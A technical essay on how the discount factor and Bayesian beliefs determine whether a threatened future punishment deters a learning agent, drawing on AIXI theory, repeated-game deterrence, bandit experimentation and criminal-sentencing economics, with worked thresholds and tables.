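# Planning Horizon and Deterrence by Future Punishment in Discounted Bayesian Agents

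## Background: agents that learn, discount and plan

Deterrence prevents an act through the prospect of punishment. A threat can fail in two ways: the agent may not believe it, or may believe it but give little weight to a punishment that far in the future. Both failures can be measured in a discounted Bayesian agent, which assigns probabilities to the ways its environment might work, updates them by Bayes' rule on new evidence, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, counting later rewards less than earlier ones. Economists use such agents to study repeated games and experimentation. In the theory of artificial intelligence, the idealized version is AIXI, a mathematical model of a learning agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Even a punishment that does not exist can deter AIXI, because an unlucky starting belief can make it avoid the actions that would show the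 belief to be false.

### Steps, percepts and policies

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the general form of the problem. At each time step $t = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ from a finite set and then receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. In Leike's example, a robot's actions are its motor movements and the data it sends over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal. The history $h$ is the full record of actions and percepts so far.

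A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action (or a probability for each action) for every history. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability of each possible next percept for every history and action. The agent does not know the true environment, $\mu$.

In the general problem, the percept at step 3000 may depend on what the agent did at step 3, which is all that delayed punishment requires. Most work on reinforcement learning makes the stricter assumption that the last observation and the current action determine the probabilities of the next percept. A second common assumption is that the environment is ergodic, which Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, informally describes as having no traps, so the agent can always get back, whatever it does. The general problem makes neither assumption, so some mistakes may be irreversible.

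Rewards must be bounded above and below, but the specific range from 0 to 1 matters little. Leike points out that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant and adding another constant does not change which policies are best, at least where the environment's probabilities sum to 1.

### Discounting, value and the effective horizon

An agent that runs forever may collect an infinite total of reward, and then "maximise the total" gives no guidance. A discount function removes the problem. It attaches a weight $\gamma_t \ge 0$ to each step, with a finite sum over all steps. The weight still left from step $t$ onwards is

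$$\Gamma_t = \gamma_t + \gamma_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+2} + \dots$$

The reward at step $k$ has weight $\gamma_k$ whatever step the agent has reached. This makes the agent consistent over time, meaning that it does not change how it ranks two future rewards merely because they are closer. The standard choice is geometric discounting, $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$ for a fixed discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which gives $\Gamma_t = \gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$.

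The on-policy value of $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, after a history $h$ that ends just before step $t$, is the expected discounted reward from then on, divided by the remaining weight:

$$V^\pi_\nu(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_t r_t + \gamma_{t+1} r_{t+1} + \dots \mid h\right]$$

The division keeps the value between 0 and 1 at every age. A reward of 1 at every step always has value 1, and a reward of 0.5 at every step always has value 0.5. Without the division, the value would shrink with the remaining weight as the agent aged. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that weight is 9 at step 1 and about 0.0003 at step 100, so an old agent would seem to have almost nothing left to gain or lose.

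Under geometric discounting, the value equals $(1-\gamma)$ times the expected reward of the current step plus $\gamma$ times the expected value from the next step on. Suppose an agent chooses between a greedy option, which gives reward 1 now and 0.2 at every later step, and a patient option, which gives 0 now and 0.5 at every later step. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the greedy option has value $0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28$ and the patient one $0.45$. At $\gamma = 0.2$ the values are $0.84$ and $0.1$, so changing the discount factor alone reverses which option is better.

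An agent that knows its environment can find the best policy by planning. It considers each action it could take, each percept that might follow, each action it could take next, and so on. It calculates the value of a policy by taking the maximum over its own actions and the probability-weighted average over percepts. A best policy exists if the sets of actions and percepts are finite, rewards are bounded and the discount sum is finite.

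How far ahead does such an agent look? Strictly speaking, forever, if $\gamma_t$ never reaches 0. But most of the weight lies in a finite stretch, and the effective horizon measures its length. For a small share $\varepsilon$ it is the smallest number of steps $H$ such that

$$\frac{\Gamma_{t+H}}{\Gamma_t} \le \varepsilon$$

Under geometric discounting the ratio is simply $\gamma^H$, so $H$ is $\ln\varepsilon/\ln\gamma$, rounded up, and does not depend on $t$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the effective horizon is 7 steps for $\gamma = 0.5$, 44 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 459 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$. The last move, from 0.9 to 0.99, looks small and lengthens the horizon tenfold. (Other discount functions behave differently, and some have a horizon that grows as the agent ages.)

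Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count, but their combined effect on a policy's value is limited. Leike shows that cutting off the value of any policy after $H$ steps gives an error of at most $\varepsilon$, in every environment.

The agent with the shortest horizon is the one-step agent, which chooses only for the reward of the current step. No single sequence of weights $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots$ produces this behaviour at every step, because the step that receives the weight would have to change as the agent advances. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) allows for this by making the weights depend on both the current step and the step of the reward. A one-step agent then puts weight 1 on the current reward and 0 on all others, so its effective horizon is 1 for every $\varepsilon$ below 1. We can also think of this agent as the limit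 of geometric discounting as $\gamma$ goes to 0.

### Beliefs about the environment

The agent must plan without knowing which environment it faces. A Bayesian agent starts with a class of candidate environments and a prior, which gives each candidate $\nu$ a weight $w(\nu)$. It predicts with the weighted average of the candidates, the Bayesian mixture, usually written $\xi$. After each percept, it computes the posterior weights by multiplying each candidate's current weight by the probability that candidate assigned to the percept, then dividing by the probability the mixture assigned to it.

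For example, an agent might pull a lever that pays either 1 or 0. The lever pays 1 with probability 0.8 in environment A and 0.4 in environment B. The agent starts with a weight of 0.5 on each candidate environment, so its mixture assigns probability 0.6 to a payout of 1.

- The lever pays. The weight of A becomes $0.5 \times 0.8/0.6 \approx 0.67$, and B drops to 0.33. The mixture now gives the next payout a probability of about 0.67.
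- It pays again. A rises to 0.8 and B falls to 0.2.
- The third pull yields nothing. A had given this a probability of 0.2 and B one of 0.6, so the mixture had given it 0.28. A falls back to about 0.57.

The value of a policy under the mixture is the average of its values under the candidates, weighted by the posterior. "Pull the lever forever" is worth 0.8 in A and 0.4 in B. The agent therefore values it at 0.6 before the first pull, 0.72 after two payouts and about 0.63 after the miss.

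Because updating multiplies the weights, no evidence can raise a weight of 0. If the true environment starts at 0, the agent can never come to believe in it. Aslanides gives this as the reason for universal priors, which assign a positive weight to every environment in the class.

AIXI is the agent that maximises expected discounted reward under a universal prior over a class of environments. The class contains every environment whose probabilities a computer program can approximate from below, which includes every computable environment. The usual prior gives each environment $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$, its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and one whose shortest program is 30 bits long gets about one in a billion. The prior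 strongly favours simple environments but rules out none in the class.

Program length depends on the machine that runs the program, so the definition refers to a particular universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can simulate every other one. There are infinitely many to choose from, but the choice does limited harm for pure prediction. As Leike and Hutter (2015) recall in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, when a predictor with such a prior faces a deterministic, computable sequence of bits, its number of errors is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity, and changing the machine shifts every complexity by no more than a constant.

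That constant can be large, though. A shift of 20 bits changes a prior weight by a factor of about a million. A predictor recovers because it keeps receiving data regardless of its beliefs, but an agent that avoids an action because of its beliefs gets no data about that action. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no comparable guarantee. Their most striking example is a "dogmatic" prior, which keeps the agent following one arbitrary policy because it expects a very bad outcome if it deviates.

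So it matters in what sense AIXI is an ideal. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, put it carefully: no other agent earns more on average across all computable environments, weighted by the prior, but AIXI does not earn the most in each of them. They also stress that no uniquely correct trade-off exists between near and distant rewards in a task without an end. Somebody has to pick the discounting scheme, just as somebody has to pick the Turing machine. (AIXI is also incomputable, so any real program can only approximate it.)

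### What an agent learns, and what it never finds out

A Bayesian agent with a universal prior does learn the value of the policy it follows. Leike proves that if the true environment $\mu$ is in the class, then for any policy $\pi$ the agent follows, the gap between its estimate $V^\pi_\xi$ and the true value $V^\pi_\mu$ goes to 0 with probability 1. The proof uses the fact that the prior gives the true environment a positive weight $w(\mu)$. The mixture $\xi$ therefore gives every event at least $w(\mu)$ times its true probability, so the agent's forecasts converge to the true probabilities, even for events arbitrarily far ahead.

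Weaker predictors can also yield accurate value estimates if the agent is short-sighted enough. Suppose a predictor becomes accurate over any fixed number of steps ahead but never over the whole infinite future. Leike's argument splits the value at the effective horizon. Forecasts up to the horizon are eventually within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. Rewards beyond it contribute at most $\varepsilon$ to the estimated value and at most $\varepsilon$ to the true value, so the total error is less than $3\varepsilon$. This works only if the effective horizon stays bounded as the agent ages, as it does under geometric discounting.

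All of this knowledge is on-policy, meaning that it concerns the consequences of what the agent actually does, so the theorem guarantees nothing about actions the agent never takes. In a variant of the lever example, the lever gives a steady reward of 0.6 in both environments, and there is also a button. A single press of the button permanently sets the reward to 1 in environment A and to 0 in environment B, starting at that step. The agent starts with a weight of 0.5 on each environment.

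Pressing the button has an expected value of 0.5 and pulling the lever has a value of 0.6, so the agent pulls the lever. The lever yields 0.6, which had probability 1 under both environments, so the update leaves both weights at 0.5. After a million pulls the agent knows no more about the button than it did at the start, although it knows the value of its own policy exactly. If A is the true environment, the agent forgoes 0.4 of value at every step and never finds out, even though a single press would be enough to distinguish the two environments.

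The agent has made no error by its own standards. It explores when it expects the information to bring enough later reward to justify the risk. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI as exploring on these terms and stopping once it has become sufficiently certain about its environment. In the button example, the agent stops while still at even odds, because the expected loss from the test is too large. Off-policy knowledge, meaning knowledge of the value of policies other than the agent's own, must then come from another source.

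### Hell, and the most that any threat can cost

The agent assigns some probability to an extreme trap behind the button. A trap is any part of an environment that the agent cannot leave and where it cannot get high reward. Leike and Hutter use the word "hell" for a trap where the reward is 0 forever, whatever the agent does. No threat can be worse than this if rewards cannot fall below 0.

Even so, hell has a finite price. Suppose that an action at step $t$ sends the agent to hell from step $t+1$ on. At each later step $k$ the agent loses the reward it would otherwise have received, which is at most 1 and carries the weight $\gamma_k$. The sum of these weights from $t+1$ on is $\Gamma_{t+1}$, and the value at step $t$ divides everything by $\Gamma_t$. The loss is therefore at most

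$$\frac{\Gamma_{t+1}}{\Gamma_t}$$

on a scale where the best possible future is worth 1. Under geometric discounting this is just $\gamma$. The loss reaches the cap only for an agent that would otherwise have received the full reward at every later step. If the future it gives up had a value of $v$ from step $t+1$ on, the loss is $v$ times the ratio.

Delay lowers the cap further. If hell begins $d$ steps ahead, the most it can cost is $\Gamma_{t+d}/\Gamma_t$, or $\gamma^d$ in the geometric case.

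| Discount factor | Effective horizon ($\varepsilon = 0.01$) | Cap if hell begins at the next step | Cap if it begins 10 steps ahead | Cap if it begins 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.001 | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

An eternity of zero reward that starts in 100 steps is thus a large loss to an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ but a negligible one to an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$. A threatened punishment that begins beyond the effective horizon can reduce the agent's value by at most $\varepsilon$, however long it lasts.

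Discounting also limits how much an agent's later actions can affect the value of its policy. Leike and Hutter use a lemma from Tor Lattimore's 2013 thesis, which says that if two policies agree for the first $k$ steps, their values at the start differ by at most $\Gamma_{k+1}/\Gamma_1$ in every environment. This cap can change over an agent's lifetime. If an agent weighs 100 steps equally and cares about nothing afterwards, the cap for policies that agree on the current step is 0.99 at the first step, 0.5 at the ninety-ninth and 0 at the last.

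This argument depends largely on reward being bounded. If punishments could be arbitrarily severe, a threatener could offset any delay by increasing the penalty. At $\gamma = 0.5$, a penalty 1,024 times as large would offset ten steps of waiting. A reward floor of 0 prevents this, and the discounted total already accounts for punishment that lasts forever.

Uncertainty about whether the threat is real reduces the expected loss further. The value under the mixture is an average over the candidate environments, so an agent that assigns the threat probability $p$ expects to lose at most $p\,\Gamma_{t+1}/\Gamma_t$ from the next step on. For a one-step agent, $\Gamma_{t+1}/\Gamma_t$ is 0, so a punishment after the current step does not affect its choice even when $p = 1$.

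## When a threatened punishment outweighs a present gain

Whether a threat deters an agent depends on both the most the agent could lose from the punishment and what it would gain by ignoring the threat. Game theorists first compared the two for a player who is certain that punishment will follow.

### Permanent retaliation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $R$ if both cooperate and $P$ if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $T$ and the cooperator gets $S$, with $T > R > P > S$. In a single round, a player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, so both defect and get $P$, although both would prefer $R$.

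When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can retaliate. In *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, Friedman (1971) used the simplest kind of retaliation, in which the players return to the one-shot equilibrium permanently after any deviation. In the prisoner's dilemma, economists now call this strategy Grim. A player using it cooperates until someone defects, then defects forever.

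Against an opponent who plays Grim, cooperating forever yields $R$ at every step, which has value $R$. Defecting now yields $T$ once. The opponent then defects forever, the best reply is to defect too, and every later step yields $P$. The threat therefore deters if

$$R \ge (1-\gamma)T + \gamma P, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \gamma \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the critical discount factor. With $T = 0.75$, $R = 0.5$ and $P = 0$ it is 1/3. (A plan to defect later needs no separate check, because it leads to the same comparison at a later step.)

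The condition can also be written as $(1-\gamma)(T-R) \le \gamma(R-P)$, which compares a one-step gain of $T-R$ with a loss of $R-P$ at every later step. Behaviour changes abruptly at the critical value. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives an example where the critical value is 1/2. Below 1/2, the only equilibrium is to defect in every period, but at exactly 1/2 many more appear, including cooperation backed by Grim.

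Friedman's punishment is credible. Once the other player has switched to permanent defection, a player can do no better than defect as well, so carrying out the threat doesn't lower its payoff.

In standard theory, the threat of punishment fails when the players know which round is last. No punishment can follow that round, so both players defect in it whatever has happened before. Defecting in the second-to-last round therefore brings no extra punishment, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier round. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) avoids this result by assuming that a player follows Grim with the same probability at every point, and so cannot plan to defect only at the end. Cooperation then depends on the same two quantities, the single gain $T-R$ and the loss $R-P$ weighted by the rounds still to be played.

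The discount factor can represent the probability that the interaction continues for another round, rather than impatience, as it does in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023). Laboratory experiments use this interpretation to control how much weight a later punishment carries. After each round, the experimenter ends the game with a probability known to the players.

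### Three thresholds for a threat that may be false

In practice, the target of a threat often doubts it. Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, models a victim who can resist or comply and a threatener who can then accept or punish. Punishing usually leaves the threatener worse off, so the threat is somewhat implausible at first. The threatener has to make it plausible enough for the victim to comply, for example by binding himself irrevocably or by appearing irrational.

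The deterrence threshold $w^*$ is the lowest probability of the threat being true at which a discounted Bayesian agent prefers to comply. Let compliance yield a reward of $v$ at every step, and let deviation yield $g$ more at the step where it happens. The agent assigns probability $w$ to an environment in which the threat is true and $1-w$ to one in which it is false. Both environments produce the same percepts as long as the agent complies, so compliance never changes $w$. Under geometric discounting, the agent therefore faces the same problem at every step and only needs to compare complying forever with deviating at once.

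The three thresholds below are an original calculation from the definition of value, not published results.

*A one-off gain, then hell.* The agent collects $g$ once. If the threat is true, hell begins $d$ steps later and the agent loses $v$ at every step from then on. The gain adds $(1-\gamma)g$ to the value, and the expected loss is $w\gamma^d v$. The agent complies if the loss is at least as large as the gain, so

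$$w^* = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,g}{\gamma^d\,v}$$

*A lasting gain, or hell.* If the threat is false, the agent gets $v+g$ at every step from the deviation on. If it is true, the agent gets $v+g$ once and hell begins at the next step. A player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma has this problem when the opponent might be playing Grim or might simply cooperate whatever happens. Deviation is worth $v+g$ if the threat is false and $(1-\gamma)(v+g)$ if it is true, which averages to $(v+g)(1-w\gamma)$. This is no more than $v$ when $w$ is at least

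$$w^* = \frac{g}{\gamma\,(v+g)}$$

*A lasting gain, or a punishment that ends.* The false threat works as before, but a true one now brings $L$ steps of zero reward, after which the agent gets $v$ again forever. The returning reward adds $\gamma^{L+1}v$ to the value of deviating when the threat is true. The threshold rises to

$$w^* = \frac{g}{\gamma\,(v+g) - \gamma^{L+1}\,v}$$

Here are the thresholds for $v = 0.5$, $g = 0.25$, $d = 1$ and $L = 10$. "None" means the formula gives a number above 1, so even a threat with probability 1 fails.

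| Discount factor | One-off gain, then hell | Lasting gain, or hell | Lasting gain, or 10 steps of zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | none | none |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.056 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.34 | 0.85 |

When the agent is certain of punishment ($w = 1$), the condition for deterrence is the same as in the repeated game. For the one-off gain with $d = 1$, the threat deters if $\gamma v \ge (1-\gamma)g$, which rearranges to $\gamma \ge g/(v+g)$. For the lasting gain followed by hell, it deters if $\gamma(v+g) \ge g$, which is the same condition because the agent expects to enjoy the higher reward for only one step, however long it would otherwise have lasted. In the prisoner's dilemma, $T$ is $v+g$, $R$ is $v$ and $P$ is 0, so the critical discount factor is also $g/(v+g)$, or 1/3 with these numbers. An agent with $\gamma = 0.1$ is below 1/3, so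 none of the threats in the table can deter it.

### Patience and one-off gains

When the gain comes only once, a more patient agent is easier to deter, and the probability of punishment needed to deter it approaches zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the agent complies if it gives the threat a probability of at least one half. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a probability of one in two hundred is enough, because the gain falls in a single step that carries 1% of the agent's total weight, while hell takes away nearly all the rest.

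A universal prior gives a weight of about 0.001 to a hell with a 10-bit program, which would be enough to deter an agent with that prior from this one-off gain once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.998. If the agent's horizon grows as it ages, it can start to obey a threat that it ignored when young, without any new evidence for it.

Delaying the punishment weakens the threat because each extra step divides the threshold by $\gamma$. The threshold rises much faster for an impatient agent than for a patient one. If hell begins 20 steps after the deviation instead of one, the threshold rises from 0.056 to 0.41 at $\gamma = 0.9$, but only from 0.005 to 0.006 at $\gamma = 0.99$. At $\gamma = 0.5$, even the certainty of hell no longer deters the agent.

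With the same rewards, a hell that is certain to follow still deters the agent when delayed by up to 2 steps at $\gamma = 0.5$, 28 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 527 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$. The last delay is longer than the effective horizon of 459 steps (at $\varepsilon = 0.01$) because a one-off gain of 0.25 adds only 0.0025 to the value at $\gamma = 0.99$. An eternity of zero reward that begins just beyond the effective horizon lowers the value by about 0.005, twice what the gain adds.

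### Laboratory evidence on belief and patience

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) provides evidence on whether people respond to threats in this way. It pools data from 15 papers on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 2,415 subjects and about 157,000 choices, and compares cooperation with the critical discount factor and with an index that is very close to a deterrence threshold.

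For the index, they suppose that the other player either plays Grim or always defects. A player who cooperates with a constant defector gets $S$ instead of $P$ in the first round, and so loses something by complying with a threat that was never there. The index is the highest probability of Grim at which defecting is still the best choice. If that loss, $P-S$, equals the temptation, $T-R$, the formula simplifies to

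$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{T-R}{R-P}$$

This is exactly the threshold for a one-off gain with hell at the next step, with $R-P$ in the place of $v$.

A 1978 experiment by Roth and Murnighan had payoffs of this kind, with the temptation and the loss both equal to half of $R-P$, so the one-off column of the table applies to it. At a continuation probability of 0.105, cooperation is not worthwhile even if the player is certain that the other player uses Grim. The player must assign Grim a probability of at least 0.5 when the continuation probability is 0.5, and at least about 0.06 when it is 0.895.

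Roth and Murnighan found first-round cooperation of 19%, 30% and 36% at these three probabilities, a much weaker response than the thresholds suggest. Their subjects played only one repeated game in each condition, against a programmed opponent. In later experiments people played many repeated games in a row, and Dal Bó and Fréchette used those data to estimate cooperation at Roth and Murnighan's payoffs. The estimates are 49%, 55% and 62% for the first game, and 20%, 50% and 81% for the fifteenth. So people seem to learn by playing how much a future punishment matters, though the estimates for the fifteenth game come from fewer subjects and a narrower set of experiments.

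The critical discount factor alone predicts people's behavior poorly. By the fifteenth game, 53% of subjects cooperated in the first round when Grim could sustain cooperation, compared with 17% when it could not. Nearly half therefore defected even when the threat of certain punishment should have deterred them.

Doubt about the other player explains part of this. Dal Bó and Fréchette contrast two experiments that both meet the critical condition. In one, the continuation probability was 0.875, the temptation and the loss were each a third of $R-P$, and cooperation was very high. In the other, the probability was 0.75, the temptation equalled $R-P$, the loss was eight times $R-P$, and cooperation was very low. Their formula gives belief thresholds of about 0.05 for the first and 0.80 for the second. But the thresholds leave much unexplained. Where cooperation was the better choice for someone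 who thought the other player equally likely to cooperate or defect, only 63% cooperated by the fifteenth game.

### Lasting gains

If deviation brings a lasting gain when the threat is false, patience strengthens the threat much less. The threshold falls from 0.67 at $\gamma = 0.5$ to 0.37 at $\gamma = 0.9$, then barely changes as $\gamma$ rises further. It cannot fall below $g/(v+g)$, which is 1/3 here.

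When the gain is also permanent, patience adds weight to both the gain and the punishment. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the first step stops mattering and the agent faces a bet between two permanent outcomes. With probability $w$ it loses $v$ forever, and with probability $1-w$ it gains $g$ forever. It complies if $wv \ge (1-w)g$, which does not depend on $\gamma$. A 10% belief in hell is therefore enough to keep a patient agent from taking a one-off gain of 0.25, but not a permanent gain of the same size, however patient the agent is.

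Changing the rewards can lower the threshold. The threshold is about 0.05 for an agent with $v = 0.9$ and $g = 0.05$, because the agent already receives nearly all the reward it could and would lose all of it if punished, compared with 0.83 for an agent with $v = 0.05$ and $g = 0.25$.

The threshold for a one-off gain depends on $v$ in the same way. At $\gamma = 0.9$, cutting $v$ from 0.5 to 0.05 raises it from 0.056 to 0.56. At $v = 0.01$, even the certainty of hell does not deter the agent, whether the gain is one-off or lasting. Leike makes a similar point about AIXI under a dogmatic prior. The agent disobeys only if it expects very little from obeying, because it then has little to lose.

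### Punishments that end

Most punishments end eventually. If the gain from deviating is one-off, this weakens the threat, but the one-off threshold still falls as the agent becomes more patient. When 10 steps of zero reward replace hell, starting at the next step, the threshold is 0.085 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.053 at $\gamma = 0.99$. It approaches $g/(Lv)$, or 0.05, instead of 0, because an infinitely patient agent compares the gain with the total reward it would lose.

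Economists have studied a similar trade-off in detail for crime and imprisonment. Polinsky and Shavell (1999), in *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence*, assume that a person refrains from a crime if the probability of imprisonment times its total disutility is greater than the benefit. If each year in prison is equally bad but people discount later years, each additional year adds less disutility than the one before. At a discount rate of 10% a year, doubling a sentence from 5 to 10 years raises its disutility by only 62%. Doubling the probability of imprisonment doubles the expected disutility at any discount rate.

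In one example, each year in prison has a disutility of 10, the discount rate is 25%, and an offender has a 50% chance of a 10-year sentence. The expected disutility is 22.32. Raising the sentence by a fifth, to 12 years, increases it to 23.28, while raising the probability by a fifth, to 60%, increases it to 26.78. Even an endless sentence at the original 50% probability would increase it only to 25, because the offender discounts later years so heavily.

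(The result does depend on each year being equally bad. Polinsky and Shavell note that if prison becomes harder to bear as time goes on, then without discounting a longer sentence deters more than a proportionate rise in its probability.)

*Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence* (Mastrobuoni and Rivers, 2016) estimates how much offenders discount the future. In 2006 Italy released more than 20,000 prisoners who had less than three years left to serve. Those who offended again could have to serve the remaining time on top of any new sentence. Two people with the same original sentence could face different punishments for the same new crime, depending only on when they had first gone to prison. About 22% returned to prison within 17 months. Mastrobuoni and Rivers estimated an average discount factor of 0.74 a year from how reoffending fell as the expected sentence grew.

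At an annual discount factor of 0.74, doubling a 5-year sentence adds 22% to its disutility and doubling a 10-year sentence adds 5%. At 0.95, a more common figure in economics, doubling would add 77% and 60%. The estimates varied a lot between groups, from 0.66 for immigrants to 0.99 for the better educated. I would not rely too heavily on the exact number, because the method estimates discounting from how extra years deter less and less, and the same would happen if prisoners gradually got used to prison.

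The prison cases involve a one-time gain. When the gain is lasting and the punishment is temporary, greater patience first strengthens the threat and then weakens it. In the table, the threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.48 and then rises to 0.85 as $\gamma$ increases. The actual minimum is about 0.45, near $\gamma = 0.82$.

At $\gamma = 0.5$ the effective horizon is 7 steps, so the agent can hardly tell 10 steps of zero reward from hell. At $\gamma = 0.9$ those 10 steps still hold 65% of the weight that remains after the deviation. At $\gamma = 0.99$ they hold less than 10%. As $\gamma$ approaches 1 the threshold approaches 1 too, so any agent that is less than certain of the threat will defy it if it is patient enough. Deviating has become a test with a limited price. If the threat is true, the agent loses 10 steps and goes back to complying, now certain that the threat is real. If it is false,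 the agent has the higher reward forever. (Patient learners in games have the same motive to experiment.)

This is consistent with a well-known theorem of Fudenberg and Maskin, because their players know that punishment will follow a deviation. They prove that in two-player games, temporary punishments are enough to sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the other could hold them to, provided the players are patient. After a deviation, each player holds the other's payoff as low as possible for a fixed number of periods. Then both return to the original path, and any deviation during the punishment restarts it. Since the punishment is certain, no player can hope for a lasting gain from deviating. In the formula above, a temporary punishment that is certain also deters a patient agent, as long as the $L$ lost rewards of $v$ add up to more than $g$. When the agent doubts that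 punishment will follow, patience gives more weight to the lasting gain it might get by deviating.

Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, reach a related result in a model of conflict over time, where agents who value the future more end up with a less efficient outcome. Their model is not about doubtful threats, but it is another case where patience hinders cooperation.

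The threatener can lower the threshold by making the punishment longer, but only up to a limit. At $\gamma = 0.99$, raising $L$ from 10 steps to 100 lowers the threshold from 0.85 to 0.45, and 1,000 steps bring it down to 0.34, the same as for hell. Further lengthening has almost no effect. Fudenberg and Maskin encounter this limit in a game where punishing hurts the punisher more than the offender. The punisher then needs a heavier threat to make him carry out the punishment, whoever has to punish him needs a still heavier one, and so on. Without discounting, each punishment can last longer than the one before, but this fails with discounting because "arbitrarily long punishments are not arbitrarily severe".

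## Patient learners and false threats: bandits and the Code of Hammurabi

An agent that doubts a threat can test it by disobeying once, and a patient agent has good reason to do so if the punishment would be temporary. Starting in the 1970s, economists studied whether discounting Bayesians run enough such tests to discover that a belief is false. An early case was a seller who does not know the demand for a product.

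### Settling on the worse arm

A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two levers, or arms, whose odds the gambler does not know. The gambler learns about an arm only by pulling it, and may give up some reward to do so. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, pointed out that a seller has much the same problem, because the seller learns how many customers would buy at a given price by charging it. He showed that a seller who experiments optimally among a finite set of prices may still never learn which is best.

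The result extends beyond prices. Francetich and Kreps (2019) state in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II* that when the arms are independent, any amount of discounting leaves a positive probability that the optimal learner settles permanently on the worse arm.

The following original calculation shows how large that probability can be. One arm always pays 0.5. The other pays 1 with probability 0.6 if it is good and 0.4 if it is bad, and otherwise misses and pays 0. The agent starts with even odds that the uncertain arm is good. Each payout from that arm multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each miss divides them by 1.5, so the agent only needs to track how far misses lead payouts. It pulls the uncertain arm until the lead reaches some number $k$, then switches to the safe arm. The switch is permanent because the safe arm reveals nothing about the uncertain one.

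To find $k$, suppose the agent considers pulling on until the lead grows by one more. Let $a$ be the average of $\gamma^\tau$, where $\tau$ is the number of pulls this takes if the arm is good (and $\gamma^\tau$ counts as 0 if it never happens). For a bad arm the average is $1.5a$. Pulling on raises the agent's value by $0.1(1-a)$ if the arm is good and lowers it by $0.1(1-1.5a)$ if the arm is bad. The agent therefore gives up at the first $k$ for which

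$$1.5^{-k}(1-a) \le 1-1.5a, \qquad a = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-0.96\gamma^2}}{1.2\gamma}$$

If the arm is good, misses will at some point outnumber hits by $k$ with probability $(0.4/0.6)^k$, which is the probability that the agent abandons the better arm forever.

| Discount factor | Lead of misses at which the agent gives up | Its belief at that point that the arm is good | Chance of abandoning a good arm |
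|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 6 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 11 | 0.011 | 0.012 |

The chance approaches 0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1 but is positive for every $\gamma$ below 1. An agent with $\gamma = 0.5$ gives up if the first pull is a miss.

Francetich and Kreps prove a similar result for a broader problem, in which the learner has finitely many hypotheses and one of them is true. As the discount factor approaches 1, the value of the best strategy approaches what a learner who knew the truth would earn. At any fixed discount factor, the learner's beliefs converge, and from some point on it chooses only what looks best for the current step.

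A learner in their model could learn the true hypothesis with probability 1 by trying everything at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and otherwise doing what looks best at the time. Its average reward would then approach the best possible. But a discounting learner gives nearly full weight to the reward it loses in the early tests, and less to the benefit, much of which comes late. In simulations, Francetich and Kreps found that methods that reliably reach the truth, such as Thompson sampling, can do badly when later rewards count for less. Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis at random according to the learner's current beliefs and acts as if it were true.

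Other people can make learning harder still. In *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, the buyers consider what the seller will infer from a refusal, and the seller often does best to post prices that reveal nothing useful.

### Beliefs that actual play never contradicts

Players in a game who never take an action can stay wrong about how the others would respond to it. In 1993 Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced self-confirming equilibrium to describe this situation, and they later used it to study false threats in *Superstition and Rational Learning* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006).

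In a self-confirming equilibrium, every strategy in use is a best response to some belief about the other players and about chance. The belief must be correct at every point of the game that play reaches under that strategy, and it may be wrong everywhere else. A Nash equilibrium is more demanding: players act as if they also knew what would happen if they deviated. (Two people in the same role may hold different beliefs in a self-confirming equilibrium, since each has seen only their own games.)

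Impatient learners can stay in such an equilibrium even when it is not a Nash equilibrium. They choose the action they expect to give the highest immediate reward, and information about other actions has no value to them. Patient learners experiment, which removes some of the false beliefs.

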